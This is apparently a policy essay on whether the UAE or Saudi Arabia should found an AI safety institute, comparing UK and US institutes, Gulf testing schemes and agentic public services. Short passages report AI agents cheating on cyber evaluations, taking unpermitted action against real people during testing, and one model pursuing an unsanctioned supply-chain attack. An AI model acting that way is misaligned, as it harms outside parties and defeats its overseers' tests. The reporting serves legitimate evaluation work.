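# Should the UAE or Saudi Arabia found an AI safety institute? The arguments for and against

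## What an AI safety institute does, and who builds AI in the Gulf

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023. The United States announced its own the same month, Japan followed in February 2024, and other countries, including Canada and Australia, have since set up their own. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia do not appear to have one.

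The UAE and Saudi Arabia both train their own AI models, host large data centres, and are putting AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) into public services. A government that builds, hosts and uses AI has obvious reasons to want staff who can find out what a model is able to do. It also has reasons to hesitate. Few people anywhere know how to do this testing. Gulf developers' models are weaker than the best American ones, so the danger from them may be small. The state also largely owns these developers, so it would be testing its own companies. The strength of these arguments depends on what an institute does day to day, which is not clear from its name.

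### What sets an institute apart

A regulator can order a company to do something and punish it for refusing, while an institute can normally only ask. A standards body writes documents that describe good practice, and its staff may never work with a model. A certification lab checks a finished product against a fixed list of requirements and grants or withholds a certificate. An institute mostly has no such list, because part of its job is to work out what the requirements should be. It produces findings about how much a particular model could do under particular conditions.

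The difference from a university group is subtler, since both can use the same methods, but a government institute may have better access to models and information. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) argued in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that government status probably helped the early institutes negotiate access to leading models, because a company that refused risked tougher enforcement later. They added that other agencies may share sensitive information with a government body that they would withhold from outsiders. The UK institute (AISI) similarly holds that state-backed evaluators can draw on such information when they assess risks to national security. Neither advantage is automatic. A new institute whose government has little leverage over American developers would have to find another way to obtain access to their models.

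In practice, these roles also overlap. The European Union's AI Office both enforces the EU's AI law and evaluates models. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards body.

### The first institutes, and what became of them

Araujo and colleagues surveyed AI safety institutes in 2024, when the oldest had existed for less than a year. They sorted the work of the British, American and Japanese institutes into research, standards and cooperation. Research was mostly practical experiments on what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. Standards work ranged from draft guidance, such as the American draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, to shared testing procedures. Cooperation covered agreements with companies and other governments, and an international network of institutes that was about to hold its first meeting. All three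 involved evaluation, the structured testing of a model. Researchers design the tests, standards-writers turn them into common procedures, and governments exchange the results.

The three bodies differed widely in ambition. The UK had committed around £100 million and was the only one to have published substantial evaluation results. The US institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million. Japan had announced that its institute would do no research and development of its own and would use tests and findings from partners abroad. A Gulf government could therefore point to precedents ranging from a large research laboratory to a small office that mainly applies other people's work. According to the same survey, critics were already complaining that the institutes duplicated existing standards bodies and were too close to industry.

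Since then the British and American bodies have both moved towards national security. The founding announcement, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave the British body a brief ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). It is now a directorate of the UK's science and technology department and says its evaluations cover risks to national security and public safety. It has more than 100 technical staff, up from a little over 30 researchers in May 2024. Mint's September 2026 opinion column *AI oversight* put its budget at about £66 million a year, compared with $10 million for the American equivalent. In October the UK government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

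The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The rhetoric changed more than the job. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (May 2026), CAISI still evaluated leading models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements, so all five big American developers were taking part.

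But they take part by choice, and the arrangement is fragile. CAISI had no permanent legal standing when Tom's Hardware wrote about it, and one of its directors had lost the post after four days because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing models' hacking abilities. A month later the government had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

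### One evaluation from start to finish

Some evaluations resemble an exam, with several hundred questions and an answer key. The ones that have drawn the most attention in 2026 are much bigger. The UK institute, for example, uses "The Last Ones" to measure whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack by itself.

The staff first need a network to attack. The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated company network with planted weaknesses. It has about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete them. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI design and build its ranges, according to AISI's testimonial in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

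In a run, the model starts with access to the network, software tools, a goal and a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write). It works without human help until it succeeds or the budget runs out. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written largely by AISI staff, explains that the model is told whether it has completed the whole task but gets no feedback on partial progress.

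If the model has finished *m* of the 32 steps after using *t* tokens, the run scores *m*/32 at that point. The institute repeats the attack, usually ten times for each model, and plots the average score against the tokens used. It also counts the runs that finished all 32 steps. Scoring by steps distinguishes a model that stalls at the start from one that stops just short of the goal, which a single pass or fail would not.

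No model had finished the course before April 2026, when Anthropic gave the institute a version of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, a score of 0.69. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, or 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. The institute first reported that it completed 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and in May reported 3. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by then a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed 6 of 10 runs. It had also become the first model to complete the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs.

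Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval), so the sample is too small to rank Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5. The evidence is firmer that, within a month, two companies' models went from being unable to complete the attack to being able to. This result has limited application outside the laboratory, because the simulated network has no defenders watching it and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone has given it access, and says it cannot tell how the model would fare against a well-defended one.

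Running such a test once is cheap. In July, AISI put open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) through the same range. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* priced a full 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same run cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got about as far as Opus 4.5, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse. An institute's main costs are building the range, keeping it secure and understanding what happened in it.

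Saving on computing power would still be a mistake, because it changes the test results. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they examined on The Last Ones were still making progress when they ran out of tokens at 100 million. An institute that stopped at 10 million would publish a lower score and might mistake it for the most the model can do. The effect also tends to be larger for newer models, so a small token budget would underestimate the most important models by the widest margin.

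Staff are harder to find than tokens. An evaluation needs people to design an attack that is realistic and still scorable, run the machines, and read very long records of what the model did. Reading the records has become a bigger job. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may reflect a shortcut that the designers never intended, and it takes an expert to spot one. Tests also become too easy as models improve. Models have now beaten both ranges, so AISI has to build harder ones with active defences, and an institute that copies the 2026 version will have a test that the best models have already passed.

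An institute also has to contain the AI systems it tests. During what it called a routine cyber evaluation, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained action, without permission, against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on), and in October it described changes to the security of its testing systems and the work still to do. AISI is the best-funded institute of its kind, so its experience is probably the strongest practical warning to any government that thinks it can set up dangerous-capability testing quickly.

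Finally, an institute needs access to models, which it cannot create for itself. Anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, but AISI could test Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to provide it. Anthropic also chose to provide the second version, which produced the stronger results in May. Some tests require more than the model. For its work on safeguards, AISI has relied on Anthropic and OpenAI for non-public tools and details of how their protections work. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses to answer shows little about what it could do if someone got past the refusal. Access before a model's release, called pre-deployment access, is the most valuable to a government because it leaves time to act on the results.

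### Who builds AI in the two states

Most of the UAE's AI development takes place in Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven emirates. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon family of open-weight models, is the research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. G42, a company, builds data centres and AI systems. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs G42 and by most accounts controls it. Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund, Mubadala, hold stakes. Mubadala and G42 were the founding partners of MGX, a state-backed AI investor that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a public university that the Abu Dhabi government founded and funds, also trains AI models. The National AI Test and Validation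 Lab, which the UAE announced in May 2026, is part of the Cyber Security Council, a federal government body.

In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman oversees both the agency that sets AI policy and the fund that controls the AI company Humain. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency that sets policy on data and AI, answers to him as prime minister. Its researchers developed ALLaM, a language model built for Arabic. He also chairs the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, which launched Humain in May 2025 and still controls it. Humain builds data centres and sells AI services, and it has since taken over ALLaM, the kingdom's best-known model, from SDAIA.

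## What Gulf governments already test

The UAE may already have an AI safety institute under another name. Its government-backed National AI Test and Validation Lab tests AI models and agents. If the lab does what the British and American institutes do, the UAE has little reason to found another body. The UAE and Saudi Arabia also have several schemes that sound similar, including a seal for trusted AI companies, a system that logs what the government's AI agents do, a national risk framework and an Arabic-language benchmark.

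### The UAE testing lab

The Cyber Security Council announced the lab on 4 May 2026 with two companies, Cisco and Open Innovation AI. WAM (2026), the UAE's state news agency, reported that the lab was already operating. The Council governs the lab, and the two companies supply most of what is in it. Cisco, an American networking firm, provides the network and the computers, which run on Nvidia chips. Open Innovation AI, a UAE firm, provides the software that divides work among those chips. Each also supplies a product for red-teaming, which is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The announcement also lists the IT contractor Emircom as a "strategic" collaborator but does not describe its role.

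The lab assesses AI systems in six areas:

- Model security: how robust and safe the model is.
- Threat defence: whether the system resists prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document or web page that the model reads) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).
- Data integrity: whether the system leaks private or confidential data.
- Supply-chain security: whether anyone has tampered with the model or its weights, the numbers it learned in training.
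- Agent autonomy: what could go wrong when an agent uses tools.
- Regulatory compliance: whether the system follows UAE rules on AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity.

The rules in the last area probably include the Council's own National Artificial Intelligence Security Policy. The UAE Government describes the policy as a set of minimum security requirements, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems, patching them promptly and having humans oversee critical decisions. The Council therefore both writes rules and governs the lab that checks whether people follow them.

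The lab also aims to test against four international references. ISO 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its use of AI. Dubai Police's AI department is certified under it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Police Awarded ISO Certification for Artificial Intelligence Management System*, but the certificate covers the department's procedures and does not measure any model. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute, NIST, is a voluntary guide for organisations. The other two are closer to testing because testers can turn them into concrete attacks. MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques attackers use against AI systems, and OWASP, a software-security non-profit, lists common weaknesses in language models and agents. None of the four contains a test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a company's network.

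A system that passes receives a national certification mark. The lab offers its services to government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure, banks, hospitals, energy and telecoms companies, and UAE developers who want to show that a product meets national requirements before they sell it. The announcement does not specify what counts as a pass, whether anyone must hold the mark, or whether it lapses when a developer updates the model. The last omission is odd because Open Innovation AI's chief executive, Abed Benaichouche, said in the same announcement that securing AI cannot be a one-time exercise, since models evolve.

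Benaichouche also expects the lab to analyse "tens to hundreds of thousands of agents per year", though the official target is lower, at tens of thousands. Analysing 100,000 a year would mean about 270 a day, whereas CAISI had completed little more than 40 evaluations in total by May 2026, so the two bodies must be doing very different work. At 270 agents a day, software has to do nearly all of the testing. Running each of 100,000 agents through AISI's simulated company network ten times, at roughly $85 a run, would cost about $85 million a year in tokens alone. Quick automated scans are a sensible way to look for known weaknesses in many similar agents, but they reveal little about how far a new model can get with a hard task.

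Seven months after the announcement, the lab does not appear to have published a test method, a result, a staff count or the name of any system it has refused to certify. It may have tested thousands of agents or very few. A hospital that buys a certified agent cannot judge how strict the certification is without knowing the refusal rate.

### How the lab compares with an institute

The lab tests whether an attacker could take over an AI system, while AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether an AI system could carry out a cyberattack itself. A bank's agent could resist every known prompt injection and still run on a model capable of breaking into the bank. The lab's published areas of assessment cover only the agent's defences.

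They do not mention chemical or biological weapons. Tests for these risks may still exist, since "safety" under model security is broad enough to include them and a government might prefer to keep them quiet. But such tests need specialists in chemistry and biology, and an automated service for tens of thousands of agents is unlikely to have them. The Council's public priorities are also different. Its head, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, told a summit in June that a main risk was organisations adopting AI without following "the checklist that is there", meaning best practices and international standards, according to Khaleej Times' *Top UAE official warns against unsafe AI systems, calls for cyber 'hygiene'* (2026).

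The overlap is greatest in autonomy. An agent that can send email might be tricked into forwarding confidential files, and a test of tool use should catch that. Institutes also study how long a task a model can complete alone and whether it goes beyond its instructions when nobody is watching. The lab could add such tests to its agent work, and may already have, but the announcement gives only a heading for that work.

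The lab can examine a UAE developer's product before it goes on sale if the developer brings it in. For foreign frontier models, no agreement between the UAE and an American developer has come to light like the one Microsoft made in May, which lets AISI and CAISI test its frontier models, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026). This is so even though Microsoft owns part of G42. Abu Dhabi signed four agreements involving OpenAI in November 2026, covering government services, energy, investment and education, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. The announced terms do not include early access for government testers. The lab would therefore normally test a foreign model only after its release, as part of a finished product.

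The lab has no known research output either. AISI gives away its testing software, including ControlArena and a general evaluation tool called Inspect, and says that governments, companies and academics around the world use them. It also publishes work on problems that no certification scheme yet covers, including a May 2026 report on how advances in AI could weaken people's ability to oversee it. Publishing lets outsiders find mistakes in a test. It also gives other institutes a reason to cooperate, because they can see what a partner would bring.

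The joint press release, carried by Zawya, promises "sovereign, independent assessment". "Sovereign" is fair, since the lab is in the UAE and a UAE government body controls it. The lab has no obvious reason to favour a bank or hospital that submits an agent, but its independence from its suppliers is more doubtful. One supplier, Open Innovation AI, sells its red-teaming product, OI AI Security, for both testing and securing AI applications. A company could buy the product to protect an agent and then take the agent to the lab, which would check it with the same product. Both checks would miss any flaw the product can't detect.

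AISI also uses outside suppliers, but its own large technical staff can decide what to test and dispute a supplier's results. The UAE lab may have such people too, but the announcement describes products and names no testers. The claim of independence is reasonable if the Council's own staff write some of the attacks and can overrule the software, but if contractors run everything, it mostly refers to ownership of the facility.

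On the public evidence, the lab is a certification lab that does deployment testing, which means checking finished AI products for the setting in which people will use them. This is useful because leaks and hijacked agents are probably among the most likely ways for AI in a government office to go wrong, and an institute that focused only on frontier models might overlook them. But AISI does different work, and the lab does not appear to test, for example, whether a new model could help an amateur make a nerve agent.

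People close to the UAE government have asked for more. The Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG) in Dubai proposed a national institute in July 2025, ten months before the lab opened. Its paper *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025) argued that the country had made great progress in AI but had not turned it into global leadership in AI security. In October 2026, after the lab opened, Faisal Al Bannai called for governments and independent bodies to test frontier models. Al Bannai is a presidential adviser who heads the Advanced Technology Research Council, the parent of Falcon's developer. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026), he argued that a model's builder should not be solely responsible for declaring it safe. He was describing the work of a safety institute, though he was talking about countries in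 general and not assessing the lab.

### Other checks in the UAE

The Dubai AI Seal certifies companies that sell AI products or build AI into their services. Any such company licensed in Dubai can apply free of charge to the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, an emirate-level body. The centre gives each successful applicant a serial number and a tier. IBM and the telecoms group e& were among the first to receive the highest tier, "S". Dubai Media Office's *'Dubai AI Seal' Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI* reported 325 applicants and said that companies would need the seal to join future government-led AI projects. That requirement gives Dubai leverage over suppliers, but the announcement describes no test of their models, and a seal for a company as large as IBM cannot reveal much about any one product.

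The UAE federal government's "agent control tower" monitors AI agents already in use. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, disclosed it at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai on 14 October 2026. Every federal AI agent must connect to the tower, which logs each action and each "thought", presumably the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Other agents and human staff audit the agents continuously, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026).

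This could be the most valuable of the UAE's schemes, because few safety researchers have records of agents doing real government work. Its value depends on the auditors. An AI auditor may miss the same things as the agent it is checking, and the human auditors would need the kind of expertise that AISI relies on to spot cheating. A log also contains only what an agent has done so far, so it would not show that a model used to renew passports could also write a working cyberattack. Al Olama himself defended keeping agents away from decisions about people's livelihoods by saying that "we don't know the true capabilities of technology". The tower does not do dangerous-capability testing, which is meant to discover those capabilities.

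The UAE kept announcing new testing schemes through the autumn, most of them to help companies bring products to market. The AI Sandbox, which the Dubai Future Foundation launched in October, lets companies test near-finished AI products alongside regulators. WAM's *Dubai Future Foundation launches AI Sandbox* (2026) reports that some of them may receive exemptions from existing rules, and that regulators will use the trials to identify risks and decide where the rules should change. A small office of regulators could learn a lot by watching real products fail, though mainly about those products.

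In October the Cyber Security Council also announced plans for a centre of excellence with the IT company SCC Middle East that would train specialists, support start-ups and try out new technologies, according to WAM's *UAE Cyber Security Council, SCC Middle East partner to create CoE* (2026). WAM's *UAE Cyber Security Council and Siemens Energy sign MoU* (2026) reported that in November the Council agreed to explore setting up a laboratory for the computers that run industrial equipment with Siemens Energy, and a cybersecurity centre with the security firm Check Point. In each case, as with the testing lab, the Council supplies the national priorities and a vendor supplies much of the expertise. This arrangement lets the Council move fast, but it does less to build up a staff of government scientists who can judge a frontier model for themselves.

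### Saudi Arabia's framework and language index

Saudi Arabia's main scheme is a document, SDAIA's National AI Risk Management Framework, which applies to every public and private organisation in the kingdom. The law firm Gowling WLG dates its publication to April 2026, and Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reports that SDAIA launched it in July. Arab News later reported that SDAIA then presented the method to more than 150 specialists from 45 organisations at a forum in Riyadh.

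An organisation that follows the framework describes its AI system, lists the risks, scores them, decides what to do about each one and keeps watching. The scoring is simple. The organisation rates the likelihood of a harm from 1 (a chance below 1% a year) to 4 (50% or more), rates its impact from 1 (low) to 4 (catastrophic), and multiplies:

risk level = likelihood × impact

A score of 1 or 2 is low, 3 to 6 is medium, 8 to 12 is high and 16 is catastrophic. In SDAIA's worked example, a government agency uses a language model to draft internal reports, and a person reviews everything. SDAIA finds eight risks, all medium.

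The method suits that kind of office tool but works poorly for rare disasters, which are most of what AI safety institutes worry about. A catastrophe with a chance below 1% a year scores 1 × 4 = 4, rated medium, the same as a trivial nuisance that is nearly certain to happen (4 × 1). Even a catastrophe with a 40% chance each year scores only 12, rated high. An organisation can still treat the rare catastrophe more seriously than the nuisance, but it has to rely on its own judgement rather than the score.

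Organisations also need evidence for the likelihood rating. One of the framework's seven risk categories is harmful use, which includes cyberattacks. To rate that risk, a company would need to know how much its model could help an attacker, and few companies can measure this. Gowling WLG points out that the framework sets no performance benchmarks or model-testing rules. At present each organisation has to rely on the developer's claims, foreign evaluations or a guess. An institute's findings could inform these ratings.

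The Balsam index, which the King Salman Global Academy for Arabic Language launched with SDAIA at a summit in Riyadh, does test models. It has 50,000 questions from more than 1,400 datasets, and its 67 tasks include correcting grammar, rephrasing sentences and telling causes from effects, according to Middle East AI News' *Arabic LLM index launched at GAIN*. Its partners include universities in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar. SDAIA now says that Balsam has evaluated 20 Arabic-language models, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks third globally in AI model development*.

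Balsam measures how good a model is at Arabic, which doesn't indicate whether the model is dangerous. The UAE has a similar benchmark, Alyah, for its own dialect. The Technology Innovation Institute reported that its new Falcon-Emirati model scored 84.83% on Alyah, according to Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati*. These projects show that people in both countries can write a large test, run it on many models and compare the results. Some of these people could help an institute check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Arabic. They would need new questions and colleagues who know which answers are dangerous.

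Saudi Arabia also has a permanent research body, the International Center for AI Research and Ethics. The government established it in Riyadh in 2023 under the sponsorship of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and the cabinet approved its statute in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* (2026). The next month, a UNESCO official described its mandate as strengthening research and capacity in AI ethics, according to Arab News' *'Turn shared principles into action,' Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*. That mandate could one day include testing models, but there is no sign that the center tests them now. SDAIA's president told the same forum that the kingdom was working on a comprehensive AI framework. The framework would be an obvious place to create an institute.

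### The gap in each country

By early December 2026, neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appeared to have announced an AI safety institute. The UAE had a good opportunity to do so on 25 November, when its minister of state Noura Al Kaabi spoke at an AI safety summit in Barbados. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that she discussed AI education, the Falcon models and the protection of heritage sites, but does not mention an institute.

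| Body or scheme | What it tests | Who runs it | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE testing lab | Security and compliance of AI models, agents and applications | UAE Cyber Security Council, with Cisco and Open Innovation AI | Its areas of assessment and reference standards; no methods or results found |
| Dubai AI Seal | Companies that sell or use AI | Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence | Number of applicants, tiers and some certified companies; no test method found |
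| Agent control tower | Behaviour of federal agents already in service | UAE federal government | A minister's description; no audit results found |
| National AI Risk Management Framework | Nothing directly; organisations assess their own systems | SDAIA | The method and a worked example |
| Balsam index | Arabic language ability of AI models | King Salman Global Academy for Arabic Language, with SDAIA | Size of the test, its tasks and the number of models evaluated |

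The UAE can check whether an AI agent is secure before it is deployed and monitor it afterwards. It has no government body known to measure what the underlying model could do if misused, no known right to examine a foreign frontier model before release, and no published findings that another country could check. G42 has a safety framework, but a company's promises about its models do not replace government testing.

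Saudi Arabia lacks all of this and has no known equivalent of the UAE's lab. SDAIA, which both regulates and develops AI, has told every organisation in the kingdom to assess its AI risks but has not given them anywhere to have a model tested. A Saudi ministry that wanted to know whether its new agent could be hijacked, or whether the model behind it could plan a cyberattack, would apparently have to run the tests itself or hire someone to do it.

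## The argument from AI in public services

The most practical reason for the UAE or Saudi Arabia to found an institute is that their ministries are handing work to AI agents. The argument has four premises:

1. Gulf governments are giving AI consequential work on a large scale.
2. Some of the ways this work can go wrong depend on local language, law and computer systems.
3. Neither the developers of the models nor foreign institutes test for those failures.
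4. A standing public institute would test for them better than sector regulators or hired firms.

The last premise matters most. Even if the other three are true, a government could respond by giving an existing body more staff.

### How much work the agents will do

In April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, said the country aimed to move half of its government's sectors and services to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". According to WAM's *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), he would also judge ministers partly on how quickly they made the change.

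The first four federal AI agents followed in May. They work on procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The tools described in The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) mostly help civil servants. The next agent, an assistant called Mira, will deal with the public directly. From March 2027, people will be able to ask it to handle government business for them, starting with work permits, passports, health care and education. The National's *UAE unveils government AI assistant called Mira to boost public services* (2026) reports that officials demonstrated it guiding a worker in Tagalog, a language of the Philippines. The cabinet has told every federal body to connect its services to Mira, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

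Some emirates have already gone further. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform, which has 3.8 million users, renews certain licences and medical appointments before users ask. Ajman renewed a trade licence with agentic AI in July and called it the country's first such transaction, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026).

The UAE limits its use of AI in public services. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the AI minister, told the World Economic Forum's October meeting in Dubai that officials had mapped all government services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI, according to Khaleej Times. He said the government was not considering the other 30% for automation because the risk of an error was too high, and that no AI agent may make a decision that could affect a person's livelihood.

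These limits still leave agents with important work. If agents are to deliver 50% of services and only 70% are suitable for AI, they will have to deliver about five in seven of the suitable ones, so the government cannot confine them to the easiest. The livelihood rule is also hard to apply. Mira will start with work permits, and a foreign worker who loses a permit may lose their job. Presumably an official will make the decision while the agent does the paperwork, but a wrong date or a missing document can cause an application to fail before the official looks at it. Al Olama said the rule applied "especially at this point", so the government may relax it as agents improve.

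It is less clear how much autonomy the 50% target implies. By November the cabinet's goal was a transition to models "supported by" agentic AI, which is looser than the April wording. Each ministry's own team sets the indicators for its progress, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, but he thought problems of trust and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. A ministry that meets its target by adding a chatbot to an existing service creates little need for an institute.

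Saudi Arabia does not appear to have a matching percentage, but its plan could reach more people. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has directed that every citizen, resident and visitor get an AI agent for government services, according to Okaz's *بتوجيه ولي العهد.. وكيل ذكي لكل مواطن ومقيم وزائر لتسهيل الخدمات الحكومية*. SDAIA has begun a trial with 500 users. The agent is due to launch in February 2027, and the kingdom aims to move to serving citizens through agents during 2028. People will be able to renew a passport, arrange vaccinations or register a child for school by speaking to the agent in their local dialects, according to Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia plans AI assistant for every citizen*.

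The agent shares a name with Tawakkalna, SDAIA's government-services app, and will presumably run inside it. Arab News' *Tawakkalna app expands daily digital services for more than 36 million users* reports that the app already connects people to social insurance and the Social Development Bank. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of turning up in a trial of 500 people, but it would affect 3,600 people in a full service with 36 million users. The reports of the Saudi plan also mention no equivalent of the UAE's livelihood rule.

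So the claim about scale is sound, but most of the work is still months away, and nobody outside the two governments can say how much of it agents will do unsupervised.

### Are the faults really local?

A model can be good at Arabic and still be wrong about Saudi Arabia. *Saudi-Alignment Benchmark* (Alhassoun, Alkhanen and colleagues, 2025) presents 874 questions compiled by hand, with answers checked against verified sources. Some questions cover Saudi cultural and ethical norms, and the rest cover facts about the kingdom. Some are multiple-choice, while others require the model to write its own answer.

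OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 83.3% of the questions correctly. ALLaM-7B, a small version of the Saudi model, got 81.8%, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B got 81.6%. GPT-4's lead over ALLaM-7B is about 13 questions, which is too few to say which model is better. Jais-30B, an Arabic and English model from Abu Dhabi, got 21.9%, a score so low that it may partly reflect trouble with the format of the questions. Even so, building a model in the Gulf does not guarantee that it will be accurate about the region.

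The multilingual models did best on norms, but ALLaM did best on knowledge of Saudi Arabia, which is probably closer to what a government assistant needs. The models also did worse when they had to write their own answers, as a government assistant does, so a multiple-choice test would make such an assistant look more reliable than it is.

The study has clear limits as evidence for an institute. It measured cultural accuracy rather than safety, and it did not test agents. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do much better. The study shows that models make mistakes a general test could miss, but not how often those mistakes would hurt anyone.

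The argument from local law and computer systems is simpler and does not depend on a benchmark. A developer in California cannot test whether an agent applies the UAE's current work-permit rules, or reads a Saudi ministry's database correctly, unless the governments supply the rules and a copy of the system. The same applies to AI used on the roads. *Saudi Arabia's AI ambitions put human oversight in focus* (Hussain, 2026) notes that AI models often need adapting to the kingdom's traffic patterns and driving behaviour.

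The claim that nobody tests for local faults is harder to support. Developers do not publish every test they run, so outsiders cannot tell how much they test in Gulf Arabic. OpenAI has agreed to work on Abu Dhabi's government services and has a commercial reason to make sure its products work there. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that another 17 companies have joined FedAI, the shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. Those companies have the same commercial reason to make sure their products work.

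The third premise is therefore too strong. A weaker, more plausible version is that foreign institutes have little reason to learn the rules of a Saudi ministry, and that the companies that do test have a stake in the result. The ministry still lacks a tester who knows the local system and doesn't profit from approving the agent.

### What Al Bannai asked for

Faisal Al Bannai made a similar case in October, when he said that a model's builder should not be the only one to vouch for it. He wanted independent reviews, common benchmarks, and safety standards that change with the technology.

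He also thought that scrutiny should rise with the stakes, so an AI that makes choices in a hospital or controls traffic needs more scrutiny than one that writes someone's email. He tied testing to national control, telling the Abu Dhabi audience that a country that cannot test and modify the AI it relies on is "a hostage to someone else giving you a black box".

In the remarks that Khaleej Times reported, Al Bannai did not propose an institute or name a body to do the reviews. An institute would satisfy him, but so might a larger testing lab or a contract with a foreign auditor.

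His point about stakes supports deployment testing. The same model can be harmless in an email program and dangerous in a hospital, so dangerous-capability tests on the model alone would miss most of what worried him. He also said that the Technology Innovation Institute is developing AgentGuard, a set of filters meant to stop agents from doing things they shouldn't, and admitted that it would not catch everything. By his own rule, someone other than its developer should find out what it misses.

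### A benefit claim in Gulf Arabic

Benefit claims are a good test of the last premise because they are a realistic use of AI and a mistake costs someone money. In Kazakhstan, an AI system examines photographs and videos of an applicant's home and advises whether the household needs welfare payments. It had handled 99,000 applications by August 2026. A separate system had awarded 12,000 benefits automatically since July, without the usual district and regional approvals. The labour minister said AI had cut the time for some decisions from two days to 10 minutes, but BAQ.KZ's *99 тысяч заявок на АСП обработали с помощью ИИ в Казахстане* (2026) gives no error rate.

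The Gulf has not gone this far. The nearest case is in Saudi Arabia, where the social development ministry plans an agent to help elderly people, disabled people and orphans obtain services or in-kind support, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *وكيل الشمولية الرقمية" خدمة تفاعلية في السعودية تنطلق قريبا* (2026). The UAE's livelihood rule would presumably stop an agent from refusing a claim, but not from preparing one.

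Suppose a woman asks such an agent for income support, speaking Gulf Arabic into her phone. The agent turns her speech into text, fills in the form, looks up her records in government databases, applies the eligibility rules and recommends an amount, which an official approves.

She says that she has three *ʿyal*, which means children in Gulf Arabic, but the related formal Arabic word *ʿiyal* means dependants. An agent that takes the formal meaning would record three dependants without asking further questions. It would leave out her elderly mother, whom she also supports, so her payment would be too small. The software would not crash, and the official would see nothing wrong with the form.

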